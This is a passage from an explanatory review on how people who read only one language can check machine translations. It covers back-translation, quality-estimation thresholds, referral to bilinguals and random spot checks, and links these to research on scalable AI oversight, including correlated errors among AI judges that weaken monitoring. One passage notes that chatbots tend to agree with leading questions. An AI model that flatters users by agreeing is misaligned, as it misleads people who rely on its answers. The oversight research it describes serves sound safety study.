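A parent who reads only English can't use back-translation to check a translated letter from a Spanish clinic. Turning the English back into Spanish would produce a second text that the parent can't read. Ki and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only people who can read the source, and say that people who can read only the translation still need to be studied.

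Some tools would still work. Quality estimation software uses both texts, so it can score an inbound translation as easily as an outbound one. Highlights might be more useful, since they would mark English words that the parent understands. A language model could write its explanation in English. But in each case, the parent would have to rely on the software for what the Spanish means.

The parent can compare the first translation with one from a second system. The clinic's message, about two tablets at eight unless the child has a fever, might lose its exception in one English version and keep it in the other. The parent wouldn't know which version was right, but would know what to ask the clinic. Software could also write questions based on one translation and show the answers from both in a table.

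The parent could also ask a chatbot about the Spanish letter directly, preferably in a new conversation that doesn't include the English translation. It is better to ask "When should my son not take the tablets?" than "He can take them at any time, right?", because a leading question makes the model more likely to agree. The parent can't ask about an instruction they don't know exists, so it would also help to request a list of every number, condition and warning in the letter and check each against the translation. These methods are plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested them on inbound readers.

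Agreement between systems can also be misleading. Two systems may both translate the clinic's ambiguous "sus pastillas" as "his tablets" because that reading seems more likely. Each extra system used to check a medical letter also receives a copy of it. Mao and colleagues point out that judging a translation and deciding what personal text to share are separate decisions for which users need different information.

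### How many bad translations get through

A translation that passes a check can still be wrong, and how often this happens depends partly on what share of the system's translations are wrong to begin with. Suppose that 10% of a system's translations are bad, and that a checking tool flags 70% of the bad ones and 20% of the good ones. These numbers are invented, but the flagging rates are close to those of people using question tables, who rejected 69% of unsafe translations and 15% of safe ones.

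Of 1,000 translations, 100 are bad and 900 are good. The tool flags 70 of the bad ones and 180 of the good ones. It passes the other 30 bad ones and 720 good ones, so 30 of the 750 translations that pass, or 4%, are still bad. In symbols, if *b* is the share of translations that are bad, *d* the share of bad ones the tool flags and *f* the share of good ones it flags:

P(bad | passed) = b(1 − d) / [b(1 − d) + (1 − b)(1 − f)]

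The tool has cut the risk from 10% to 4%, which is worthwhile for everyday messages but may not be enough for a hospital that hands out hundreds of pages a week. Most of the warnings are also wrong, since only 70 of the 250 flagged translations (28%) are bad.

With a better translation system, an even smaller share of the warnings would be right. If only 1% of translations were bad, the same tool would flag 7 bad ones and 198 good ones per 1,000. Only about one warning in thirty would be right, and users might start ignoring them.

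Accuracy figures from experiments also depend on how many of the translations are unsafe. Half of Ki and colleagues' translations were unsafe, so a person who accepted every one would have scored 50%. In a setting where 10% are unsafe, the same person would score 90%, higher than any group in the study, while catching no errors. Overall accuracy is therefore less useful than knowing what share of unsafe translations people reject and what share of safe ones they reject.

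### Two checks with the same blind spots

A cautious user might add a second tool and accept only translations that pass both. Suppose the second tool also flags 70% of bad translations and 20% of good ones. How much it helps depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first:

| Checks | Bad translations passed | Good translations passed | Share of passed translations that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
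| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One tool | 30 | 720 | 4% |
| Two tools whose mistakes are independent | 9 | 576 | 1.5% |
| Two tools that miss mostly the same errors | 27 | 576 | 4.5% |

In the third row, the second tool catches 70% of the 30 bad translations that the first one missed. In the last row, it catches only 3 of them, because both tools fail on the same ambiguous words and rare terms. Its false alarms are still independent of the first tool's, so it also rejects 144 more good translations. The user is left with fewer translations, and a slightly larger share of them are bad than after one check. But the user would probably be more confident in them because they passed two checks.

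Research suggests that different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they are more likely to give the same wrong answer if both are accurate overall, or if they share a developer or basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Neither result is about translation checkers specifically, but the same models now translate, write explanations and answer questions about texts. If a parent asks two leading chatbots about a Spanish letter, the second may therefore add little as a check on the first.

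Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured what this overlap does to a panel of AI judges. The errors of their ten judges had an average correlation of 0.21, which sounds low. A standard formula converts *n* judges with average correlation *r* into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Their panel of 10 judges is equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21), or about 3.5, independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that number above 1 / 0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of the researchers' comparisons between AI systems, the winner's lead was statistically significant when they treated the judges as independent but not when they accounted for shared errors.

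Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify which mistakes the judges share. For translation tools, a bilingual person would have to supply those examples. Monolingual users can see when two tools disagree, but they can't find the errors that both tools miss.

Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another of the same kind. Mehandru and colleagues suggest combining quality labels with back-translation, since the labels helped physicians recognise good translations and back-translation helped them catch dangerous ones. Nobody in their study saw both, so it is unknown how well the combination works.

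### AI critiques and evidence

Oversight researchers have also found that the form of AI help matters when people judge AI output. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking of answers from Gemini. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

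On 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting the raters decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave raters help from the same AI on the difficult sentences. Raters over-relied on the AI when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence, but not when it showed only search results and quoted evidence, which raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Once raters had become better at the task, the evidence no longer helped and the more leading kinds of assistance made them worse. A tool that helps new users of translation software might likewise need retesting after they have used it for a few months.

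Back-translations and question tables resemble the quoted evidence because they give users something to compare and let them judge for themselves. Written explanations are closer to a verdict. The translation results fit this pattern fairly well, although explanations did help people catch unsafe translations. The comparison is weaker for the evidence itself, because a fact-checker can read a web page directly, while a monolingual user checking a Spanish sentence must rely on more machine output, which may contain the same error.

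Over-reliance may also depend on when people see the AI's advice. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied less blindly on AI advice if they had to make their own decision first. Ki and colleagues' participants always decided first, but someone using an ordinary app sees the translation and any reassuring message together, so over-reliance may be more common in real use than in the experiment.

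Evidence can also reinforce a mistake. Recchia and colleagues found that online research made people more confident in wrong answers. They attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. They also cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two did alone. A translation tool could borrow their method of arguing both sides by presenting the best case that a translation is faithful and the best case that it isn't, but a monolingual user would still struggle to judge claims about the Spanish.

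Critiques can also go to the model instead of the user. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had a small language model criticise a larger one's answers, which the larger model then revised. The critic could just mention a missing condition or suggest checking a special case, without knowing the right answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, the larger model's first-attempt score rose from 43 correct (71.67%) to 45 (75.00%), even though the critic alone could solve only 40% of them. On an instruction-following test, a different pair of models improved from 61.61% to 72.11%.

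Part of the gain may have come from getting a second try. Jin and colleagues also tested critiques chosen, where possible, because they had led the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one. On the instruction test, the model still did better with these critiques than with none. On difficult science questions, however, it eventually did slightly worse with them than without any critique.

A monolingual user could be this kind of critic. Someone who knows no Spanish can still tell a translation system, "Check that every condition in the original is in your version." The system might then restore the missing fever, or it might change something that was already right, and the user couldn't tell which. When Jin and colleagues used critiques for training, they avoided this problem by keeping only the critiques that led to a correct answer. They had answer keys to check against, but for a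 translation, someone who reads both languages would have to provide one.

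## Monolingual people who translate with machine help

Twelve years before Cotra proposed sandwiching, researchers asked people who knew no Chinese to correct machine translations of Chinese texts. This and several similar experiments had the main parts of sandwiching: non-experts, a machine that handled the foreign language better than they could, and grading by bilinguals or against professional translations. Participants had to produce a better translation, usually of a text they couldn't read, whereas those in the experiments on checking tools mostly had to accept or reject one.

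Translation systems of the time could match many foreign phrases to English ones, but they often produced bad English, so monolingual people had plenty to repair.

### Ten students translate the news

In *Enabling Monolingual Translators*, Koehn (2010) gave ten Edinburgh students who knew neither Arabic nor Chinese four short news stories in each language. The students edited the machine's finished English translation for half the stories and translated the other half themselves with suggestions from the system.

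The suggestions came from a statistical translation system, which cut each sentence into short phrases, considered up to 20 English versions of each phrase, and searched for a probable combination. Users normally see only the combination the system chooses. Koehn's interface also showed the alternatives for each phrase, ranked by probability, and suggested ways to finish the sentence as the student typed. If one wording made no sense, the student could look for others that fitted together better.

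Koehn had no bilingual judges, so his judges compared each sentence with a professional's English translation instead of the original. They accepted a sentence only if it was fluent and had the same meaning. They also graded three other professional translations of the same stories.

| | Arabic sentences correct | Chinese sentences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students editing the machine's translation | 35% | 26% |
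| Students with phrase options | 34% | 30% |
| Professional translators | 61% | 66% |

Overall, the students correctly translated about 35% of the Arabic sentences and 28% of the Chinese ones. The phrase options made no real difference for Arabic and helped a little for Chinese. They seem to have helped most with a Chinese sports story, where students correctly translated 36% of sentences with the options and 12% without.

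Individual scores varied widely. One student got half the sentences right in both languages, while another got only 12% of the Chinese ones right. On the Arabic stories, three students scored between 48% and 50%, about the same as the weakest professional (49%), though each of these scores has a margin of error of roughly 10 points.

Scores also varied by story. For an Arabic story about Iraqi forces taking over security, students got around 40% right and professionals got 50%. For one about arrests and a suspicious car in Britain, students got 10% to 13% and professionals got 60%. Koehn suspected that knowledge of the topic mattered. This is plausible, but Koehn didn't measure what the students knew, and the quality of the machine translations also varied.

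The sports story shows how knowing about football can help. The machine's version of one sentence ended with "the united states and kai in the americas cup final performance". One student worked out that the next match would probably be the last of the tournament for the United States and its goalkeeper, Keller. Another wrote that Colombia and the United States would probably "end up in the Americas Cup as the final performance". But knowing about football doesn't help with a name the machine has mangled beyond recognition. The machine turned the name of the spokesman Johndroe into "Strong zhuo", and a student who tried to repair this wrote "Qiang Zhuo".

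### How far to trust a reference translation

The professionals' low scores are partly due to strict judging. All three judges who saw "Heavy Rains Plague Western India Leaving 43 Dead" rejected it, although it meant almost the same thing as the reference translation. But professionals also made real mistakes, such as changing 243 millimetres of rain to 243 centimetres.

A larger experiment shows that grading against a reference can miss a lot. Schwartz, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Machine Translation and Monolingual Postediting*, had eight people edit machine translations of 3,003 Russian sentences. None could really read Russian, though one had studied it briefly. A monolingual judge, who was also one of the editors, compared the edited sentences with reference translations and accepted 63.8% of the edits. The judge gave their own work the highest score of the eight, 72.0%.

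Bilingual judges then rated that editor's 950 sentences using the Russian as well. They found that 599 (63%) fully conveyed the original meaning or were better than the reference. The monolingual judge had accepted 684 sentences, 168 of which had lost at least some of the meaning, and had rejected 83 of the 599. Checking against a reference therefore produces errors in both directions, even though it gives a monolingual judge far more information than an ordinary user has.

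Several editors said they could tell which documents had been written in English and then translated into Russian, because those were much easier to repair. If they were right, the scores overstate how well the editors would do with texts originally written in Russian.

Koehn's results allow a comparison with professionals, but not a calculation of the gap recovered, because nobody scored the machine's unedited translations. Those scores would be the natural baseline, since a monolingual person can't translate Arabic without help, and comparing against them would show what the people added.

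If the machine alone got none of the Arabic sentences right, the students closed 35/61, or 57%, of the gap between it and the professionals. If it got 20% right, they closed (35 − 20) / (61 − 20), or 37%. If it got 35% right, they added nothing. The machine's actual score was probably low, since Koehn's judges required good English and the machine seldom produced it. But in that case, some of the students' improvement came from tidying the English of sentences whose meaning was already clear.

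### An experiment that measured both ends of the gap

Albrecht, Hwa and Marai (2009), in *Correcting Automatic Translations through Collaborations between MT and Monolingual Target-Language Users*, scored the unedited translations. They gave eight people who couldn't read Chinese four passages to correct, two from the news and two from a Chinese translation of Jack London's novel *Martin Eden*. Each person corrected two passages with only the machine's English and two with an interface that also showed dictionary entries for the Chinese words, drew lines connecting those words to the English ones, and could retranslate any part of a sentence on request.

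Two bilingual judges, who saw the Chinese, rated each translation mainly on how much of the meaning it conveyed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the machine's translations averaged 0.35. People raised this to 0.42 without the interface and 0.53 with it, while a bilingual translator scored 0.83. With the interface, people closed about 37% of the gap between the machine and the bilingual translator, compared with 15% when they had only the English. They also took longer with it, at 6.3 minutes per sentence instead of 2.5.

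Most of the benefit came from difficult texts. On a simple product announcement, people did no better with the interface than without it. On an article about Michael Jordan's knee injury, they scored 0.62 with it and 0.35 without. Of the four people who used the interface on that article, the two who knew more about basketball scored 0.70 and 0.73, close to the bilingual's 0.73, while the other two scored 0.57 and 0.46. This supports Koehn's suspicion about topic knowledge, but only weakly, because the sample is so small.

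Noticing an error was often easier than correcting it. One Chinese character can mean either "beautiful" or "the United States", and the machine translated a remark about a man's response to beauty as "He was sensitive to the United States". Many participants suspected a mistake, but none of the resources listed the right meaning, so they couldn't fix it.

Albrecht and colleagues also calculated that picking the best of the four assisted versions of each sentence would raise the average to 0.70. But they picked the best versions using the bilingual judges' scores, which a group of monolingual users wouldn't have.

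### MonoTrans: people on both sides of the language barrier

Another approach is to involve people who can read the original but don't know the language of the translation. Hu, Bederson and Resnik (2010), in *Translation by iterative collaboration between monolingual users*, described a system in which two such groups work together, with machine translation as their only link. The second version, MonoTrans2, would work like this for a Spanish text that people want in English:

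1. The machine translates a Spanish sentence into English.
2. English speakers mark phrases that look wrong, suggest better versions and vote on them.
3. The machine translates the new versions back into Spanish. It also traces each marked English phrase to the Spanish words it came from.
4. Spanish speakers read the back-translations and vote. They can also rephrase the original sentence, or explain the marked words with a paraphrase, a picture or a web link.
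5. The machine translates any paraphrases into English and attaches the pictures and links to the matching English words. The cycle can then repeat, and the votes decide which version wins.

Suppose the machine translated the clinic's "sus pastillas" as "your tablets". An English speaker might mark "your" as doubtful, and a Spanish speaker could change the phrase to "las pastillas del niño", which should come out as "the child's tablets". If the English left out the exception for fever, English speakers would see nothing wrong, but a Spanish speaker could notice its absence from the back-translation.

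Hu, Bederson and colleagues (2011) tested MonoTrans2 on children's books, with Spanish speakers and German speakers. They counted a sentence as correct only if two bilingual judges each gave it 5 out of 5 for both fluency and adequacy. Google Translate alone got 10% of sentences right, and MonoTrans2 got 68%.

If bilingual translators would have scored 100%, the groups closed (68 − 10) / (100 − 10), or 64%, of the gap. Nobody measured the bilinguals' score, and Koehn's professionals fell far short of 100% under a similarly strict standard. A lower bilingual score would mean the groups closed more of the gap: 72.5% if bilinguals had scored 90%.

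### Text messages from Haiti

After the January 2010 earthquake in Haiti, people sent emergency text messages in Haitian Creole, which few responders understood. Bilingual volunteers translated them, some within ten minutes. Hu, Resnik and colleagues used such messages to study what could be done if there were too few bilinguals (*The Value of Monolingual Crowdsourcing in a Real-World Translation Scenario*, 2011). They recruited 26 English speakers in the United States and four Creole speakers in Haiti.

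Over 13 days, the two groups worked on 657 sentences, but only 207 got at least three candidate translations and three votes for the winner. The researchers had reference translations for two sets of these. Two English speakers compared each translation with its reference, and a sentence counted as correct only if both gave its translation full marks for adequacy. The number of correct sentences rose from 18 to 30 out of 76 in one set and from 15 to 23 out of 60 in the other.

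This table compares the results with those of the other experiments. The percentages in the last column are only roughly comparable because the Chinese scores are average ratings, while the others are shares of sentences that met a strict standard.

| Text | Machine alone | People with the machine | Experts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese passages, English text only | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.83 | 15% |
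| Chinese passages, full interface | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 37% |
| Children's books, MonoTrans2 | 10% | 68% | 100% (assumed) | 64% |
| Haitian messages, 76 sentences | 24% | 39% | 100% (assumed) | 21% |
| Haitian messages, 60 sentences | 25% | 38% | 100% (assumed) | 18% |

The messages were harder to translate than children's books because they contained abbreviations and broken grammar, and one message seldom gave any context for the next. The Creole speakers also had slow internet connections, and the researchers discovered after the experiment began that the Creole translation of their instructions was bad. The groups translated about 300 words a day, compared with about 2,000 for a professional.

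The Creole speakers' explanations seem to have helped. Among 330 sentences that at least one person had worked on, those with more explanations improved more in adequacy, but not significantly more in fluency. We would expect this if the explanations supplied meaning that the English speakers couldn't have guessed. Sentences that went back and forth more often improved less. The researchers suspected that these sentences were harder, but they couldn't confirm this by looking at sentence length.

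Hu, Resnik and Bederson (2014), in *Crowdsourced Monolingual Translation*, report that three versions of MonoTrans produced significantly better translations than either machine translation alone or monolingual editing without help from people who could read the source. But including those people makes MonoTrans a less strict test of oversight, because the two groups together knew both languages. An equivalent for AI would be a task where one person knows exactly what is needed and another can judge the result, but they can communicate only through the model. Someone supervising a model that knows things nobody else does has no equivalent of the Creole speakers, who could read the source, to ask.

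### The Chinese Room

The tool in *Translating a Language You Don't Know in the Chinese Room* (Hermjakob, May and colleagues, 2018) replaces the finished machine translation with the materials a translation system learns from, including dictionaries, notes on grammar, and lists of probable translations for each word. It also spells foreign words in the Latin alphabet, because English speakers found unfamiliar scripts nearly impossible to work with. The name "Chinese Room", which Albrecht and colleagues had also used for their interface, comes from the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following instructions, without understanding the language.

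Two of the tool's developers translated ten Bengali sentences without knowing the language. A Bengali speaker who had translated the same sentences judged the developers' versions better than their own. The developers had missed only one word, and knew they had missed it. This is encouraging, but a test with ten sentences, two developers and one non-professional judge can't show how well ordinary users would do. For Oromo and Tigrinya, the available dictionaries and translated texts were too small for people to translate most sentences confidently.

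Hermjakob and colleagues attributed monolingual translators' success to people's command of English and knowledge of the world, which they considered "far superior to those of a computer". That was reasonable in 2018, but language models now write fluent English and have more knowledge of most subjects than the average editor, so a monolingual person has much less to add.

### What is left to repair

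Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with large language models. Recent research on people who edit machine translations has mostly involved professionals. *QE4PE* (2025) studied whether marking suspected errors helps editors, and all its participants were professional translators. *CHORUS* (2026) describes a tool that gives professional translators several AI assistants.

*Beyond Human-Only* (2024) reports that editing improved poor translations more than good ones, though good ones could also improve. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), language models edited human translations. Measured by an automatic error score, one version of Google's Gemma 4 improved translations from English into Chinese by 0.43 points, but those into Spanish and German by less than 0.1. A version of OLMo, another open model, made the translations into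 all three languages worse.

*Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* suggests that most of the remaining errors are visible in the translation alone, which would still leave monolingual editors a lot to do. Four professional translators marked errors in Portuguese translations of travel reviews and eBay help pages, first without the English and a week later with it. The researchers classified 325 of the 333 reported errors, or 98%, as detectable from the Portuguese alone. For example, one system used three different words for the Great Wall of China, including the word for the wall of a room.

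This figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary users. The translators all knew English, so they could often guess what had gone wrong. People also sometimes miss errors they could detect. One translator marked 6 errors in a set of texts without seeing the English and 17 with it. Popović's annotators likewise missed most omissions when they saw only the translation.

Six of the eight errors that the researchers classed as undetectable were major. In one error, a system dropped a sentence telling eBay users that they need an account to bid. Another error turned a "steep" mountain ridge into an "incredible" one. A monolingual editor would have no reason to change either passage, however good their Portuguese was.

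Editors can also make translations worse. In the *Martin Eden* passage, one person without the interface rewrote a garbled sentence about a man nearly knocking over some books, and its score fell from 0.34 to 0.26. The more sentences a system gets right, the more this matters. Suppose an editor works on 1,000 sentences and spoils 2% of the correct ones. With an older system, the editor can repair 40% of the wrong sentences. With a newer one, most errors are invisible, so the editor can repair only 10%. These numbers are invented:

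| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before editing | 300 | 950 |
| Wrong sentences repaired | 280 | 5 |
| Correct sentences spoiled | 6 | 19 |
| Correct after editing | 574 | 936 |
| Gap recovered, if experts score 100% | 39% | −28% |

If the editor left alone anything that reads well, they would avoid most of the damage but repair at most five sentences in a thousand.

Even an edit that doesn't change the meaning can do harm if it makes a wrong sentence sound right, because later readers have less reason to suspect it. In the original of Koehn's sports story, a player couldn't win the match alone, and the American team were "young guards". The machine translation contained "it's even a fist" and something about four young guards. A student changed this to "It is a fight with 'four young guards at the beginning of their careers'", which is more fluent but still wrong.

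With today's systems, monolingual editors may help more by asking questions than by rewriting. An English-speaking parent can ask the clinic whose tablets the letter refers to, and the clinic's answer adds information that neither the parent nor the translation system had. A repeat of MonoTrans with a modern language model could test how much such answers still help. Unlike in Koehn's experiment, bilingual judges would need to grade the unedited translations, the monolingual groups' versions and a professional's work by the same standard.

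## Deciding when to call in a bilingual

Monolingual editors do less damage if they keep only the sentences they feel sure of and send the rest to a bilingual checker. This is called *referral*. It suits a clinic where a bilingual has only an hour a day to check translations that would take a full day, though a clinic may not have anyone available even for that hour.

Suppose the clinic has 1,000 translations, 50 of them bad, and the bilingual can check 100. If the staff choose 100 at random, the bilingual will find about 5 of the bad ones. If the staff send the 100 they doubt most, and these include all the bad ones, the bilingual will find all 50. But suppose 20 of the bad translations are clumsy, 30 are fluent, and the staff doubt only the clumsy ones. Then the 30 fluent ones go out to patients, and giving the bilingual another hour won't help unless someone also sends translations that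 nobody doubts. Referral is safe only if non-experts doubt the bad translations, and the museum visitors misled by a translation were about as confident as those who had read an accurate one.

### An expert who knew no French

In *Monolingual Post-Editing by a Domain Expert is Highly Effective for Translation Triage*, Schwartz (2014) tested how well one editor's doubts about a machine translation identified where a bilingual was needed. The editor, a native English speaker who knew the subject but had no training in French, worked on a translation of a French research paper about using machine translation on a literary work.

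Schwartz split the paper into 241 segments, mostly sentences but also headings, footnotes and parts of tables. The monolingual editor saw three English versions of each segment, from Google Translate, the mainly rule-based Systran, and Moses, an open-source statistical system. The editor then typed a fluent English version, which could borrow from any of the three, and gave it one of four confidence labels. A bilingual editor worked on every segment not labelled "confident". A bilingual judge who had done none of the editing then graded all 241.

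| Editor's label | What the bilingual editor did | Segments | Fully correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Nothing | 209 | 202 |
| Verify | Checked the segment | 11 | 10 |
| Partially unsure | Dealt with the doubtful part | 13 | 11 |
| Completely unsure | Edited or retranslated the segment | 8 | 8 |

The bilingual editor handled only 32 segments, or 13% of the paper, and 96% of the finished translation was fully correct. Three of the 32 still had errors, a higher rate than among the segments the monolingual editor was confident about, presumably because the monolingual editor had referred the hardest ones.

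### The seven errors the editor missed

The most worrying of the seven errors came near the start of the paper. The French sentence means roughly "Current machine translation techniques can produce translations of ever-increasing quality." The editor's version was "Current machine translation (MT) techniques continue to improve." It leaves out a clause, so the techniques are improving instead of the translations. The sentence is fluent and true, so knowing the subject gave the editor no reason to doubt it. The error does little harm here, but the Seattle translation lost its instruction about medicines in the same way. A crude comparison of lengths might have helped, since the French has 19 words and the English has 8.

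One other error was hard to see in the English because the French "l'oeuvre", meaning the literary work, became "the data", which sounds natural in a research paper.

Four more errors were visible to anyone who read the English carefully. In a sentence about a survey of readers, "lecteur" became "player", which is what the word means when it refers to a disc player. The phrase "en l'état" ("as is") became "in the state", and another sentence contained the phrase "the most technical of the work aspects". The judge gave the lowest grade, 6 out of 10, to "The text you have successfully reproduces faithfully the content of the article by Powers." The seventh error was a web address, which apparently lost marks because the English left out a stray space.

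A second English reader would probably have caught those four, but only someone who compared the English with the French, or at least compared their lengths, was likely to catch the missing clause.

The experiment had one editor working on one document, and French is close to English in vocabulary and word order. Even for similar work, seven errors in 209 segments could reflect a true error rate from about 1.5% to 7%. Schwartz didn't have a non-expert edit the same paper, so the experiment can't show how much the editor's expertise helped. No one graded the translations before editing, so it's unclear how many of the 32 referrals were necessary.

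The experiment used a paper originally written in French, so it avoids one weakness of the earlier experiment with Russian news, in which some of the "Russian" sentences had originally been English. Schwartz found that the judge in that earlier experiment had accepted 71% of the edits to sentences first written in English but only 57% of the edits to those first written in Russian.

### Letting a score decide

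Translation companies handle too many sentences to ask an editor how confident they are about each one, so some use quality estimation scores instead. In *OPAL Enable*, Nunziatini, Karageorgos and colleagues (2025) describe how software at the translation company Welocalize locks every segment that scores above a threshold, leaving human editors to review only the rest. The company sets the threshold separately for each client, language and type of content, and audits quality afterwards. Nunziatini and colleagues report savings of about 35% compared with purely human translation, but they don't report how many locked segments contained errors.

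A company can estimate how many bad translations will pass a threshold before choosing one. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, recommend taking a representative sample in which people have already marked the errors, sorting it by score, and counting the bad segments that score above each possible threshold. If 20 of 1,000 segments are bad but pass, about 2 in every 100 translations will still contain errors, even if reviewers fix every error in the segments below the threshold.

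The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. In effect, their method refers a segment when

P(error) × cost of a missed error > P(no error) × cost of a needless review

In one example, a missed error is ten times as bad as a needless review, so a bilingual should check any segment with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being wrong. If a missed error were a thousand times as bad for a hospital, the cutoff would be about 1 in 1,000, and the bilingual would have to check nearly everything.

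Good routing also requires bad translations to get worse scores than good ones. Garland and Berger used data from a 2023 translation competition to measure how often this happened when they compared a random bad segment with a random good one, where guessing would give 50%. For Chinese into English, the best scorer they tested was right 81% of the time on the weakest translation system but only 72% on the strongest. As translations improve, the remaining errors become harder to detect from scores, just as they do from fluency.

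Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, found that a scorer built on GPT-4 often gave perfect marks to GPT-4 translations in which human annotators had found errors. A company that translates and scores with the same model may therefore send too few of the model's mistakes to a bilingual.

### How many bad translations pass

Label Studio's *Building a Quality Estimation Benchmark* describes a test on 7,817 segments from real translation projects in 17 language pairs. The language technology firm Custom.MT ran six scoring systems and chose the best threshold for each, giving more weight to catching errors than to saving work. Between 11.7% and 25.9% of the bad segments still passed.

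Claude Sonnet 4 passed the fewest bad segments but also only 27.8% of the good ones, so people would have had to review most of the good translations. GPT-4.1 passed 52.2% of the good segments but also the most bad ones. Depending on the system, 21% to 31% of the segments that passed were unfit to publish.

Some of those may be matters of opinion, because the two linguists who graded each segment agreed only 71.9% of the time. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. But Custom.MT seems to have chosen the thresholds using the same segments it reported results on, which would make the results look better than they would on new text.

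Logrus Global's *Hard fact* is more pessimistic. Logrus is a translation company with an interest in human review, and its data came from a scorer released in 2020. The data, which Fred Bane presented at a translators' event, covered about 20,000 segments of technical text, mostly translated correctly from English into Spanish. No score threshold separated the critical errors from the good sentences. Depending on the language and subject, a client willing to let 5% of critical errors through could skip review for perhaps 20% to 40% of sentences. Sentences that the system had left untranslated often scored among the highest.

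That last failure suggests that some kinds of error pass more often than others. *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026) finds that automatic scores are consistently lower for scrambled or unrelated translations, but tend to miss wrong tenses, substituted titles, and old words translated in their modern sense. Moving the threshold does little to catch errors that barely affect the score.

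Users who send whole categories of text to a bilingual depend less on noticing that a particular sentence might be wrong. A nurse who can't read Spanish can still see that a page is about doses and send every such page to a bilingual. Serious errors are also more common in some categories than in others. In *AI Post-Editing in Production* (Nunziatini and Speroni, 2026), Welocalize had professional translators mark errors in 6,618 segments. Text about medical devices had roughly twice as many serious errors per segment as the next-worst category. In the company's usual setup, segments adapted from old translations of similar sentences made up 19% of the text but had 33% of the severe errors.

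### Referral in AI oversight

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same idea as *delegation*, a procedure for choosing whether a person or an AI should rate each example. Jain and colleagues used a version of this in their fact-checking experiment, where human raters took over the sentences the AI was least confident about.

That raised overall accuracy but left many mistakes in place. The AI made about 236 mistakes across the 1,918 sentences, and about 111 of them were in the 280 sentences that went to people. The other 125, more than half, were in sentences the AI was more confident about, so even perfect human raters would not have seen them.

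### Checking what nobody doubted

To find errors like the missing French clause, a bilingual has to check some translations that nobody doubted. Choosing them at random matters, since an auditor who picks the ones that look odd will miss the same fluent errors as everyone else. If a share *p* of the passed translations contain errors, the chance that *n* random checks find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

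The editor in Schwartz's experiment was wrong about 7 of 209 confident segments, or 3.3%. In a large batch with the same error rate, 50 spot checks would find at least one error with 82% probability. Rarer errors need far more checks:

| Share of passed translations with errors | Chance that 50 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 82% | 88 |
| 1% | 39% | 299 |
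| 0.1% | 5% | About 3,000 |

These numbers are correct only if the bilingual recognises every error. A bilingual who noticed only 80% would need about 3,700 checks for the last row.

An audit this small corrects few errors. If staff have passed 10,000 translations and 3.3% are wrong, checking 50 will find one or two errors and leave more than 300. But the clinic learns that its staff are passing bad translations, which it couldn't learn from the ones they refer. The staff also see what they missed, which monolingual users rarely can.

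A clinic could therefore reserve part of the bilingual's time for checking translations that the staff consider safe. Twenty random checks a week would add up to 1,040 in a year. If the bilingual found no errors in them, the true error rate would probably be below about 1 in 350. That holds only if the work stays much the same. An update to the translation system halfway through the year, for example, could make the earlier checks a poor guide to the current error rate.

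### Experts who can only rule answers out

Calling in an expert may not settle a question that spans several specialities. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be sure that the problem isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to measure an AI system's accuracy from such partial judgements. Their method uses multiple-choice questions with *K* possible answers and a specialist for each answer:

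1. For each question, researchers pick one of the specialists at random and ask whether that specialist's answer is the right one.
2. If the specialist says yes, the researchers have the correct answer and can grade the AI in the ordinary way.
3. If the specialist says no, the researchers record whether the AI avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out.

A correct AI never chooses a ruled-out answer. A wrong one does so with probability 1/(K − 1), because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the wrong answers. If *q* is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out answer, then

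estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

For example, if there are four possible answers and the AI avoids the ruled-out one 95% of the time, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.95 − 2, or 85%.

A rejection (a "no") carries less information than a correct answer, so researchers need more rejections to get an equally precise estimate. Matching the precision of 100 correct answers takes 350 rejections for a system that is 80% accurate on questions with four options, and 7,100 for one that is 20% accurate on questions with 16 options.

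The experiments show the same difference. When a model sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, its estimated accuracy was 68.8% from rejections and 70.4% from ordinary answers. When it sorted a small set of Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimates were 10.8% from rejections, with a standard error of about 16 percentage points, and 19.4% from ordinary answers. Yin and colleagues also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents. The resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

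No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers produced the rejections from existing answer keys, so every rejection was correct, whereas a real cardiologist would sometimes rule out heart disease by mistake.

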